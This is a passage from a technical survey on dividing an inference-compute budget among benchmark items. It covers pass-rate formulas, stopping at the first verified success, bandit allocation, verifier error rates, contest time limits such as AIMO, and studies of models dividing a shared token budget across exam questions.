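Dividing the pool in proportion to $1-p$, which gives harder items more, does worse here than dividing it equally, because it takes attempts from an item the model can solve and gives them to one it almost never will. Giving harder items more works better as the pool grows. With 64 attempts, the best division is 7, 16, 41 and 0, so harder items get more except for the 0.1-percent item, which gets nothing until the pool exceeds 110 attempts.

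### Stopping at the first success

So far every attempt has been assigned in advance, as when an evaluator launches them all in parallel and grades them afterwards. If a verifier can check each attempt as it finishes, the evaluator can stop working on an item as soon as the model solves it. With a cap of $k$ attempts, the average number used is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}.$$

With a cap of four attempts each, the four items use an average of 1.88, 2.95, 3.71 and 3.99 attempts, or 12.5 in total. Stopping on success therefore frees about 3.5 of the 16 attempts. Under equal caps, those attempts go unused and the score stays at 42.9 percent.

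A pooled budget can use attempts on the items that are still unsolved. The simplest way is to try every unsolved item once and repeat until the attempts run out. In the example, this scores 46 or 47 percent, depending on which items come first in each round. That is close to the 48.9 percent scored by the best division set in advance, even though this method requires no information about the items' pass rates.

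An evaluator who has both the pass rates and a verifier can do much better by always trying the unsolved item with the highest pass rate, which gives an expected score of 58.0 percent. The 5-percent item gets about seven attempts on average, because the two easier ones are usually solved quickly, and even the 0.1-percent item gets about two.

#### Why taking turns is the best uninformed rule

Suppose the evaluator knows the general spread of pass rates but not which item has which. Every failure is then evidence that an item is hard. After $m$ failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

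$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)^m\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^m\right]},$$

where the average is over the possible pass rates. For an item that could equally well be any of the four in the example, the chance starts at 18.8 percent, falls to 14.1 percent after one failure and to 6.8 percent after four.

The most promising item is therefore always one with the fewest failures, so choosing it each time means taking the unsolved items in turn. Persisting with an item does not improve its prospects, because under these assumptions they only get worse. Bae derives the result from classical work on such problems, assuming that attempts are independent and use equal compute, and that the verifier uses no compute and makes no mistakes. A better rule would need information that distinguishes one item from another.

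### How much a better division gains

Bae tested how much the division matters on real benchmarks, mostly by replaying stored samples. These included a public collection with 10,000 answers per problem for several open models, which gives a good estimate of each model's pass rate on each problem. Using those pass rates, Bae compared giving every problem 16 attempts with the best possible division of the same total that gave each problem at least one attempt. Under both divisions, attempts on a problem did not stop when one succeeded.

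The table shows how much the best division gained and what share of that gain two "harder gets more" rules captured. The target rule gives each item enough attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, up to a cap that keeps the total within budget. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains programming problems.

| Benchmark and model | Mean pass rate | Gain from best division (points) | Captured by target rule | Captured by $k\propto 1-p$ |
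|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 2.1% | 4.8 | 1% | −1% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 71% |

Both rules had the true pass rates, so their failure on the hard suites came from converting those rates into the wrong numbers of attempts. A rule that sorted problems into three tiers and gave them 21, 30 or 45 parts of the budget did even worse. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, it lost about a third as much as the best division gained.

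In the four-item example, the target rule ends up dividing the budget equally. A 95 percent chance of success takes 5 attempts on the easiest item, 14 on the next, 59 on the third and 2,995 on the hardest. With only 16 attempts available, the rule has to lower its cap to four per item, and every item reaches it. On an easy suite, most items need fewer attempts than the cap, so the rule can give the spare attempts to harder items.

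Whether a suite counts as hard also depends on the budget. In Bae's tests, the target rule captured at least half the possible gain when the average number of attempts times the mean pass rate was 4 or more, and at most 13 percent when that product was 1.5 or less. No suite fell between these values. In the four-item example, the product is 0.75, which is in the range where the rule captured little of the gain.

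Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing inference compute unequally and counted at least 13 that give the hardest items the most attempts, without giving fewer to hopeless ones. The count is rough because software screened the papers and a language model helped classify them. Many of these methods probably worked well where their developers tested them. In five of the eight papers with usable figures, the easier settings had a product of about 4 to 17, a range in which giving harder items more attempts is close to optimal.

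In practice, evaluators have to estimate the pass rates. When Bae used a similar model's results on the same problems as estimates, the greedy rule gained 3.3 to 6.6 points on MATH with the Pythia models and 2.6 points on CodeContests with Llama-3-8B, but roughly nothing on CodeContests with Llama-3-70B. When the estimates came from MATH's official difficulty levels, every rule gained only about 0.7 points because the levels were too coarse.

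### Past results as a guide

When a verifier is available, the baseline is to try the unsolved items in turn. Bae tested three standard methods for improving on this, of which Thompson sampling is the easiest to describe. For each unsolved item, the software keeps a range of plausible pass rates and draws one at random. It then tries the item with the highest draw. A failure shifts that item's range downwards, so promising items get most of the attempts, but doubtful ones still get an occasional try.

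When every item started with the same range, Thompson sampling never beat taking turns by more than 0.3 points, and the other two methods did no better. The gains over taking turns were usually larger when each item's starting range came from a related model's record on the same problems. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, taking turns solved 14.1 percent of problems with an average of 16 attempts each, and Thompson sampling with Pythia-6.9B's record solved 12.5 points more. The largest gain from any method was 14.1 points, for Pythia-6.9B with the smaller model's record. With Llama-3-8B, the gain was about 4 points on CodeContests and 2 on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs. On MATH with Llama-3-8B and 64 attempts per problem, taking turns already solved 90.3 percent, and using the record slightly lowered the score.

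Bae then added noise to the record to test how accurate it has to be. Accuracy here is the rank correlation between the record and the true pass rates, which is 1 if the problems are in the same order in both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On the Pythia tests, a correlation of 0.93 gave a gain of 12 to 14 points, a correlation of 0.67 gave 4 to 6, and the gain from Thompson sampling disappeared between 0.3 and 0.4.

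Sources of information that required less compute mostly performed near or below that level. Gemini and Claude rated the difficulty of 128 MATH problems from the text alone, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.8 with the pass rates of Llama-3-70B. For the Pythia models the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.40, and using the ratings gained at most 1.7 points. A strong model's difficulty ratings are apparently poor predictors of which problems a weak model fails. Running a smaller model on the problems first lost 1.7 to 4.2 points, because those samples used part of the same budget and gave little information about problems that the smaller model also almost always failed.

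An evaluator who runs the same suite on every new release already has a good record of earlier results. But a record from an older model directs attempts away from the items that model failed, which are where a new ability would first show. Bae found a similar problem in newly generated samples from the Qwen2.5 family. On a suite where taking turns among the problems already solved 91.0 percent of them, using a related model's record lowered Thompson sampling's result by 4.2 points and another method's by 10.9, because it directed attempts away from the few hard problems that remained.

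Blending the record with a range common to all items reduces the damage. A mixture of three parts record to one part common range eliminated the losses and kept most of the gain on the harder suite, but Bae chose that mixture after seeing the results. Bae recommends choosing the mixture by cross-validation, which kept less of the gain (1.6 of 2.9 points).

These models are small by current standards, with the open ones ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments reuse old samples instead of generating new ones. Bae leaves open whether frontier reasoning models would show gains of this size. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the advantage of trying likelier items first follows mathematically.

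### When the verifier makes mistakes

Pooling relies on the verifier more than equal caps do, because once an item passes the check, its remaining attempts go to other items. If the verifier wrongly accepts an answer, the model gets no further attempts at that item. Bae simulated this at 16 attempts per problem, using a related model's record and comparing Thompson sampling with taking turns.

| Wrong answers accepted | Gain on MATH, Pythia-1.4B (points) | Gain on CodeContests, Llama-3-8B (points) |
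|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If 5 percent of wrong answers are marked as correct, an item that the model can never solve leaves the pool after 20 attempts on average. About 64 percent of the MATH problems were unsolvable for Pythia-1.4B. Once most of these unsolvable problems have left, the pool is nearly empty whichever order the evaluator chose, so a good order no longer helps.

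The errors also limit what any amount of compute can achieve. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer but accepts wrong ones with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the first accepted answer is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, this is about 51 percent for an item with a pass rate of 5 percent and 2 percent for one with a pass rate of 0.1 percent, and more attempts can't raise it.

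In Bae's model, how much of the gain remains depends almost entirely on the error rate multiplied by the average number of attempts. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, half of the possible gain remained when this product was about 0.25. Keeping half the gain therefore requires an error rate of at most about 1.6 percent with an average of 16 attempts per item, or 0.4 percent with 64. The grader of Humanity's Last Exam discussed earlier, which accepted one wrong answer in 2,186, would meet either limit.

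Rejecting correct answers is much less harmful. When the verifier rejected 20 percent of them, the gain grew in two of the four tests and fell by at most 0.2 points in the other two. A false rejection lowers an item's effective pass rate, but the item stays in the pool, so the model can solve it again.

Unit tests and proof checkers are usually accurate enough for pooling, but learned scorers, which are models trained to rate answers, often aren't. Bae tried a well-known scorer on MATH problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30 percent of the time, with two attempts per problem. The scorer preserved about half of the gain from a better order (1.1 to 1.7 points out of 2.5). But a better verifier would have helped far more than a better division of the budget, since taking turns solved only 3.5 or 12.6 percent of the problems with this scorer, depending on how strict it was, compared with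 25.6 percent with a perfect verifier.

### Published methods for dividing compute

Researchers have built several systems that divide compute automatically. They differ mainly in what information they use and when they get it.

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, decide how to divide the budget before the model has answered anything. A trained predictor estimates how much additional samples would improve the best answer to each question, and the system puts extra samples where it expects the largest improvement. For questions with right and wrong answers, this improvement is the quantity $p(1-p)^k$ from above, so a good estimate of the pass rate is enough. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, estimated the pass rate in two ways, by asking the model how likely it was to succeed and by training a simple classifier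 on its internal activations. Dividing the budget using either estimate beat dividing it equally. Knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was correct was less useful than knowing the pass rate, because a single success or failure is weak evidence about the next attempt.

In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, Zuo and Zhu (2026) treat the suite as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns about them from the results. Their basic method gives every open item one more response per round and closes an item when a response scores above a threshold. With a perfect verifier, this is the same as taking turns. They prove that solving every item with high probability takes roughly $\sum_i 1/p_i$ attempts this way, compared with $N/\min_i p_i$ for an equal division, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the four items above, that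 is 1,027 attempts against 4,000, and both totals are large mainly because of the 0.1-percent item.

Taking turns works badly on a suite with many unsolvable items. On MATH problems that a small Llama model had failed 16 times, Zuo and Zhu got better results by giving more of the budget to items whose responses varied more. Unsolvable problems often produced similar broken or incomplete responses, while solvable ones produced a range of proper answers. The argument for taking turns ignores the fact that a failed response can help show whether an item is solvable.

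Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, work without a verifier. The model answers a question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and submits the most common answer. They set a penalty per sample and, for each training question, choose the number of samples that maximises accuracy minus the total penalty. Raising the penalty lowers total compute use, so a simple search finds the penalty that fits the budget. They then train a classifier to predict these choices for new questions from features such as length and wording.

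Under a majority vote, extra samples can lower accuracy, whereas $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right, never falls as $k$ rises. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of three votes is right only 35 percent of the time. The best division still gave one sample each to easy and intractable questions and the most samples to those in between.

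*Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCA, a method that divides each item's fixed number of samples among different models, programming languages and degrees of randomness. It doesn't move compute between items. Dividing the samples helps because the best setting for each item isn't known in advance. Suppose one setting solves problem A 10 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time, and another setting does the reverse. Drawing ten samples per problem from either setting alone solves 37.3 percent of problems on average, while drawing five from each solves 43.8 percent.

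The next table lists each method's gain over its baseline where both used about the same number of samples. The figures come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Information used | Gain at about equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | A prediction from the question | Up to 10% higher quality |
| Zuo and Zhu, with an answer key | A perfect check of each response | 10.7 to 11.1 points on MATH-500 |
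| Zuo and Zhu, with a learned scorer | An imperfect check of each response | 1.4 to 2.5 points on MATH-500 |
| Zhai and colleagues | A prediction from the question | 3.8 to 5.0 points on MATH, 1.9 on GSM8K |
| Zhang and colleagues | Success rates on training problems | 18.1 points on LiveCodeBench, 1.8 on LiveBench, with 8 samples |

Zuo and Zhu report a large gain from the bandit method when they use an answer key and count a question as solved if any response is correct. Most of that advantage disappears with a learned scorer, because the system also has to pick a correct response to submit. On AIME25, which has 30 questions, the gain in submitted answers was 3.33 points, or one question.

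Zhai and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 12.8 percent, but in that comparison their method used 2.58 samples per question and the fixed baseline used 2.00. The baseline could use only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples, so it used 2 when the budget was 3. The table uses their results for a budget of 2, where the method spent slightly less than the baseline. Even then the baseline is weak, because two votes that disagree have no majority. Their method still beat a harder comparison, a random division that averaged 2.98 samples, by about 4 points on MATH.

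On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, OSCA's learned division of samples among settings scored 18.1 points higher than the best single setting. Dividing the samples equally among all the settings achieved 16.0 points of that gain, so variety mattered more there than the learned division. On LiveBench, which covers mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis, an equal division did worse than the best single setting at eight samples, and only the learned division improved on it. These comparisons use equal numbers of samples, which may cost different amounts when the models have different prices.

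Compute savings also depend on how varied the questions are. *Learning How Hard to Think* reports savings of up to 50 percent with no loss of quality. According to Bae, its savings were 0 to 10 percent on a full set of chat questions and 25 to 40 percent on a subset that combined the questions with the most and the least variable answers. When extra samples have much the same effect on every question, moving samples between questions gains little.

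### Items that need a minimum spend

The greedy rule is optimal because each attempt at an item is worth less than the one before, but this isn't true of some tasks. An agent may need millions of tokens to read a codebase, build a tool and run it before it has any chance of success. In the earlier ten-item example, no item can be solved with fewer than 5 million tokens. The first million is therefore worth nothing on any item, and a greedy rule that allocates a million at a time gives no reason to choose one item over another.

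If the evaluator knows what each item needs and all items count equally, the best division gives full compute to the items that need the least and none to the rest. Unequal points make the problem harder. Suppose a pool of 10 million tokens has to cover a 3-point question that takes 6 million and two 2-point questions that take 5 million each. The 3-point question offers the most points per token, but choosing it leaves only 4 million tokens, too few for either of the others. Choosing the two 2-point questions is best and earns 4 points. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, and finding the exact optimum can be slow when there are many items.

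Prices can also miss the best choice. At any price between 0.4 and 0.5 points per million tokens, only the 3-point question is worth attempting. Below 0.4, all three are worth attempting, and together they use 16 million tokens. No price selects only the two 2-point questions. Zhai and colleagues claim that their pricing method solves the budget problem exactly, but this example shows that it does not always do so. The possible loss is at most the value of one item, which hardly matters in their suite of 200 questions but could matter a lot in a suite of ten tasks that each need half the pool.

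#### Choosing the length of an attempt

The evaluator can restore the original mathematics by making every attempt long enough to have a real chance, but then has to choose the length. Suppose an attempt of $b$ tokens succeeds with probability $p(b)$, and $r(b)=-\ln(1-p(b))$. Spending $B$ tokens on repeated attempts of that length fails with probability

$$\left(1-p(b)\right)^{B/b}=e^{-B\,r(b)/b},$$

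so the best length is the one with the highest $r(b)/b$. If a run of 1 million tokens succeeds 5 percent of the time and a run of 4 million succeeds 40 percent of the time, one long run is far better than four short ones, which succeed 18.5 percent of the time. If the long run succeeded only 15 percent of the time, the short ones would be better.

The best run length varies from item to item, and the evaluator usually has to use some of the pool to find it. A failed short run also gives little information about an item that only long runs can solve. Software that cycles through the items with short attempts could keep lowering its estimate of the chance of solving such an item without ever giving it a long enough run.

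Variation in attempt length is less of a problem when there is no such threshold. When Bae counted each attempt against the budget by its length, the gain from using a related model's record rose from 11.1 to 13.2 points for Pythia-1.4B on MATH. Correct answers tended to be shorter than wrong ones, so favouring solvable items also reduced the amount of text generated.

### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

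All the formulas above assume that a new attempt starts from scratch. An agent that keeps its notes, or reads the error message from its last submission, may have a better chance the second time. Bae excludes such attempts from the model and doesn't test them, although they are common in agent evaluations.

Taking turns between items can be worse than staying with one if the model learns from its failed attempts. Suppose there are two items and a budget of two attempts. A first attempt at either item succeeds 10 percent of the time, and a second attempt that builds on a failed first succeeds 50 percent of the time. Trying each item once solves 0.2 items on average, while spending both attempts on the same item solves $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. Staying is better here because after a failure, the next attempt at the same item has a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 10 percent for the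 untried item.

Attempts can also depend on each other, which makes repetition less useful. A model that has settled on a wrong approach may keep submitting the same answer, as happened in many of the long runs described earlier. Five such attempts are little more likely to succeed than one, so the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ overestimates their chance of success. Starting again with an empty record may help, but it discards anything useful the model had found.

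An evaluator can treat a sequence of connected attempts as one long attempt and apply the mathematics between sequences. But the mathematics doesn't determine when to end a sequence, and for a long agent run that decision may affect compute use the most. A sensible stopping rule would need an estimate of how the chance of success changes as the run continues, which a pass rate measured over fresh attempts doesn't provide.

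## Shared budgets in contests and in models' own hands

Either the program that runs the model or the model itself can divide a shared budget among items. The program starts each attempt, tracks the time or token count, and moves to the next item when the current one has used its share. The model can divide the budget only if it is given several items at once, along with the total budget.

### Contests with one limit for the whole test

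The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a series of prize contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Entrants submit a system, and Kaggle runs it on 50 hard mathematics problems. In the second contest, the winning team waited five hours for the result of each run, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. The third contest allowed five hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry that used a very simple rule to divide this time.

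The entry keeps 900 of its 18,000 seconds in reserve, which leaves 17,100 for solving. Before each problem, the program divides the time left by the number of problems left. It then runs eight attempts at the problem in parallel, and cancels the rest as soon as four agree on an answer. If $T$ seconds remain for $m$ problems and the next problem takes $u$ seconds, with $u\le T/m$, the share for the one after it is

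$$\frac{T-u}{m-1}\ \ge\ \frac{T}{m}.$$

The first problem therefore has a limit of 342 seconds, and no later problem has a lower one. If the first 25 problems took 150 seconds each, the 26th could take up to 534 seconds.

The rule gives every problem at least as much time as equal caps would, but unused time passes only to later problems, whether or not they need it. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) explains that time was harder to allocate in the second contest because the questions came one at a time. A program that must answer each question before it sees the next can't take turns among the unsolved ones, which is the best uninformed rule when a verifier is available.

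The program also has to choose how many attempts share the processor. With a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, Nitarach's entry averaged 28.3 correct answers with three parallel attempts per problem and 31.0 with eight, but scored only 26 with 32 attempts. Nitarach attributes the drop to each attempt having less time. The evidence is weak, because the entry ran only once with 32 attempts, and one of the three runs with three attempts also scored 26.

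Other contests set a shared time limit but leave more of the compute unrestricted. The table compares three of them. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* describes the conditions of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, IOAI (2026), set the rules of a track for AI models in August 2026.

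| Contest | Shared limit | Items | Equal share | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO, third contest | 5 hours | 50 | 6 minutes | One H100 |
| IOI, human contestants | 5 hours a day | 3 a day | 100 minutes | Up to 50 submissions per task |
| IOAI, AI models track | 6 hours a day | 3 a day | 2 hours | 50 submissions per problem |

In the IOAI track, each organisation runs its own model, so an organisation with more processors can do more computation in the same six hours. A run at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad gives an idea of how large the difference can be. NVIDIA's Nemotron system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), generated about 2.31 billion tokens on six problems and used 4,800 GPU-hours. That is 800 GPU-hours per problem, compared with a tenth of a GPU-hour in the third AIMO contest, and Nemotron's GPUs were newer. The system had found all six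 of the proofs it submitted before it had generated a third of the tokens. It generated the rest in rounds of search that were already running.

The Nemotron run also gives a real case of a verifier accepting wrong answers. Official graders gave full credit for four problems and one point each for the other two, but both of the system's model-based graders had credited proofs for those two. A program that stopped at the first accepted proof would have stopped working on both problems.

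### Why contest scores and capped scores differ

Under per-item caps, the result on one item doesn't depend on the rest of the suite, so an evaluator who finds a faulty item can drop it and average the others. With a shared limit, the faulty item has taken time from the others, and the evaluator can't tell from the record how the system would have done on them without it. For the same reason, a system's score on the 20 hardest problems of a 50-problem contest is not the score it would get on those 20 alone, where it would have more time for each.

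A contest score also depends on the program that divides the time and picks the answers. Nitarach's main entry used GPT-OSS-120B and averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs, ranging from 34 to 42. The contest's hosts estimated that the same model would solve about 45.5 of the private problems within 20 attempts each, and about 49 within 100. The entry's average is about ten problems below the 100-attempt estimate, so it understates what the model can do.

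Nitarach attributes the gap between the best run and the hosts' 20-attempt estimate to majority voting, which can discard a correct answer when a wrong one is more common. Voting probably explains part of the gap, but some of it comes from compute, because the entry had only eight attempts.

Comparisons between contestants and outsiders have a similar problem. In March 2025, commercial models solved all 50 of the second contest's problems with "sufficient compute", while the best Kaggle entry solved 34. The commercial systems had both better models and a different budget, so the two scores don't show how much each difference contributed. The human comparison in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) also used different conditions, as the researchers point out. The AI gave one response per run, while the students shared five hours among three tasks.

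### Asking the model to divide the budget

Several research teams have tested how well models manage a set of questions themselves. Fan and colleagues let models divide a budget while they solve the questions. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, 2026) asks models for a full plan before they start solving. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict how much computation each question will need and to skip those not worth attempting. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) puts several questions into one prompt without announcing a shared budget, which helps to interpret the other results.

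| Study | Questions in a set | Budget | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 5, 10 or 20 | One stated limit on reasoning tokens | Five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters; DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro |
| Al Nazi and Dipta | About 30 | 25 to 100% of the model's own measured cost | 20 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 in the main test | 1,024 or 512 tokens | A trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and others |
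| Pan and colleagues | Up to 12 | None stated; output limit of 32,000 tokens for reasoning models | 34 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini |

None of these experiments tests an agent that works with tools over many steps, so they are weak evidence about how a frontier agent would manage a backlog of long tasks.

### Exams with one token budget

Fan and colleagues built exams from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They made 50 exams of each length and reused the same questions in different orders and with different point values. The prompt gives the points for each question, the total token budget and the goal of maximising the total score. The model can skip questions, take them in any order and return to them later. Once it finishes reasoning or uses up the budget, it gives its final answers in a separate turn that doesn't count against the budget.

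The researchers split each reasoning record at the question labels to count the tokens used on each question. They counted a question as worked on if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate stretches of reasoning. They then measured how closely the number of tokens used on each question was related to its position in the exam.

Position and difficulty can line up by accident, so they used a partial rank correlation, which removes the part that difficulty explains. If $t$ is the number of tokens, $\pi$ the position and $d$ the difficulty, the partial correlation is

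$$\rho_{t\pi\mid d}=\frac{\rho_{t\pi}-\rho_{td}\,\rho_{\pi d}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{td}^2)(1-\rho_{\pi d}^2)}},$$

where each $\rho$ on the right is an ordinary rank correlation. The correlations in the table are averages over all seven models, and those for difficulty control for position in the same way.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
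| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Share of questions worked on, open models | 80% | 61% | 40% |

Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used less compute on the later ones, especially in long exams. The DeepSeek-V4 models reached even fewer questions than the open models did. In 20-question exams, Flash worked on 23 percent of the questions and Pro on 29 percent.

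Coverage can fall without the models making a mistake, because the total budget stayed the same as the exams got longer, and even the best division of a tight budget leaves many questions with nothing. The open models worked on about twice as many questions in the longest exams as in the shortest, 8.1 against 4.0. Following the printed order is also reasonable when every question has the same value and the model can't tell which are easy, so the models did badly only if they could have chosen better questions.

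To test this, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens per question. They rated a question by its points divided by the tokens used, or at zero if the model got it wrong. In ten-question exams with random points, the questions models worked on overlapped 59 percent with the best-rated ones, which is what chance would give, and 76 percent with the earliest ones. About a third of the reasoning tokens went to questions the same model had failed in the separate run.

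A single separate attempt is weak evidence about a question, and this noise pushes the first overlap towards chance, but it can't explain the overlap with the earliest questions.

#### Point values

The weak response to point values is the clearest failure, because the points are printed in the prompt and the models don't have to estimate them. The researchers also tested exams in which easy questions were worth the most. Putting the hard, nearly worthless questions first instead of last lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by an average of 16 to 19 points out of 100. These models still mostly followed the printed order.

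The open models did better than the headline correlations suggest. Their average scores changed by less than three points when the hard questions came first. The largest, Qwen3-32B, changed its solving order a lot when only the point values changed. With hard questions first, the correlation between its solving order and the printed order was 0.55 when hard questions carried the most points, 0.26 when all questions carried the same, and −0.25 when hard questions carried the fewest. All five open models followed the printed order least closely in the last case. So these models do respond to point values, at least when the points rise steadily through the exam, but they respond much less when the points are random.

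#### Prompts that ask for a plan

Fan and colleagues also told the models that questions might need different amounts of reasoning and asked them to plan how to use their budget wisely. In 20-question exams, this instruction raised the open models' coverage from 40 to 54 percent. Telling them they could skip questions raised coverage by 5 points, and telling them they could recheck answers lowered it slightly. All three instructions together worked about as well as the planning instruction alone.

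With planning, models spread their tokens over more questions but didn't choose the questions any better. Among the open models, the correlation between solving order and position fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, and the one between tokens and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. DeepSeek-V4 Pro became more sequential, with its correlation between order and position rising from 0.68 to 0.83.

A smaller test on code gave similar results. Four models had to predict the output of 10 or 20 short Python functions with a total of 3,000 tokens, typically enough for about three correct answers. They worked through the questions in almost exactly the printed order, with a correlation of 0.99. Asking them for a plan made little difference, which isn't surprising with so small a budget.

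### Shared budgets against equal separate caps

Fan and colleagues compared the shared budget with giving each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. In this comparison, harder questions were worth more and the questions came in random order.

| Questions | Average score, shared minus separate | Models that did better with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.6 points | 4 of 7 |
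| 10 | −0.4 points | 3 of 7 |
| 20 | −5.0 points | 0 of 7 |

The pooled budget's worse result on long exams could reflect bad management, since a well-managed pool should never do worse than equal caps. It could also reflect interference between questions, because separate prompts remove that interference as well as enforcing equal shares, as the researchers acknowledge. A model with 19 other problems and thousands of tokens of earlier reasoning in its context may do worse on a question even if it uses the right number of tokens on it.

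Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that this interference can be large. They put several consecutive questions from standard benchmarks into each prompt, so that every question appeared once in each position. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 81.7 percent with one question per prompt to an average of 52.5 percent with two to five. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics hardly changed, even with up to 12 questions per prompt.

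Most of this loss doesn't come from running out of output tokens. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, and models often failed well within the limit. Skipped questions and faulty reasoning together accounted for 42 percent of the loss for DeepSeek-R1. Smaller models had other problems. For one with 7 billion parameters, endless repetition and output that hit the limit accounted for nearly half of the loss.

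A 5-point loss in 20-question exams could therefore come entirely from interference. It could also understate the harm from dividing the budget badly, because a pool lets the model move unused tokens to other questions. Even the results from Pan and colleagues don't fully isolate interference, since a model that skips a question has in a sense allocated it no tokens. Putting all the questions in one prompt and enforcing an equal token budget for each would help separate the effects. Comparing those scores with scores from separate prompts would measure interference, and comparing them with scores under a shared budget would measure the effect of letting the model divide the tokens itself.

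Models also divided a shared budget better when their training had rewarded short reasoning. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 88.2 percent on single questions, against 93.0 percent for the model it was based on. With nine questions per prompt, it scored 66.0 percent and the original scored 49.4 percent. Two other models, also trained further from the original, did slightly better than the original on single questions but fell to 38 and 39 percent with nine. A ranking based on separate questions can therefore reverse when the same questions share a prompt.

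### Plans made before any work

Al Nazi and Dipta remove interference by separating planning from solving. Each model first answers every question in its own session, and the researchers record whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. The model then sees the full set of questions, with a budget equal to some fraction of the total tokens it used. It lists the questions it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. The model never carries out the plan, which the researchers score against the recorded results.

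They score each plan in two ways. If the token numbers are advisory, each question costs what it cost in the recorded run, and only the total limit counts. If the numbers are binding, a question scores only when its allocation covers the recorded cost, and the whole allocation is gone either way. In both cases, the plan's value $V$ goes onto a scale from random order to perfect knowledge:

$$\eta=\frac{V-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{random}}}.$$

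For example, suppose a model has a budget of 5,000 tokens and can solve three questions that need 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. It plans to spend 1,500 tokens on the first question and 3,500 on the second. If these allocations are advisory, the model solves both questions, which is the best possible result. If they are binding, it solves only the second, because the first needs 500 more tokens than the plan allows. Attempting the questions in random order solves 1.33 on average, so the plan's efficiency is 1 under the advisory rule and −0.5 under the binding rule.

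With half the full budget, efficiency averaged 0.10 across all models and four benchmarks when the numbers were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. No model led on all four benchmarks, and extended reasoning improved accuracy more reliably than it improved planning.

The models seem especially bad at guessing how many tokens they need. When Al Nazi and Dipta kept each plan's choice and order of questions but split the budget equally among the chosen questions, they closed 57 percent of the gap between the binding and advisory results. Giving each question its recorded token use plus 20 percent closed 89 percent. Binding plans still did worse than the random reference in 66 of 71 sets made up only of questions the model had already solved.

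The negative scores make the models' planning look worse than it is, because the random reference always uses the advisory rule. A random plan that also had to guess its token numbers would score lower, so −0.60 doesn't mean that models plan worse than chance under the same rule. The binding rule is also stricter than a real token limit, since a model told it has 1,500 tokens may find a shorter solution than the one it wrote without the limit. The perfect planner on this scale has the outcome of every recorded attempt, including the lucky successes, so even a planner with the exact pass rates would usually score below 1.

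These objections don't apply to the gain from equal shares, because that comparison scores both sets of token numbers by the same rule. The gain supports having a program set the token numbers, even if the model picks the questions.

### Training a model to skip questions

Models may be bad at sharing a budget mainly because they were trained on single questions. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on short exams. Each exam had three mathematics problems in a fixed order, and generation stopped when the shared token budget ran out.

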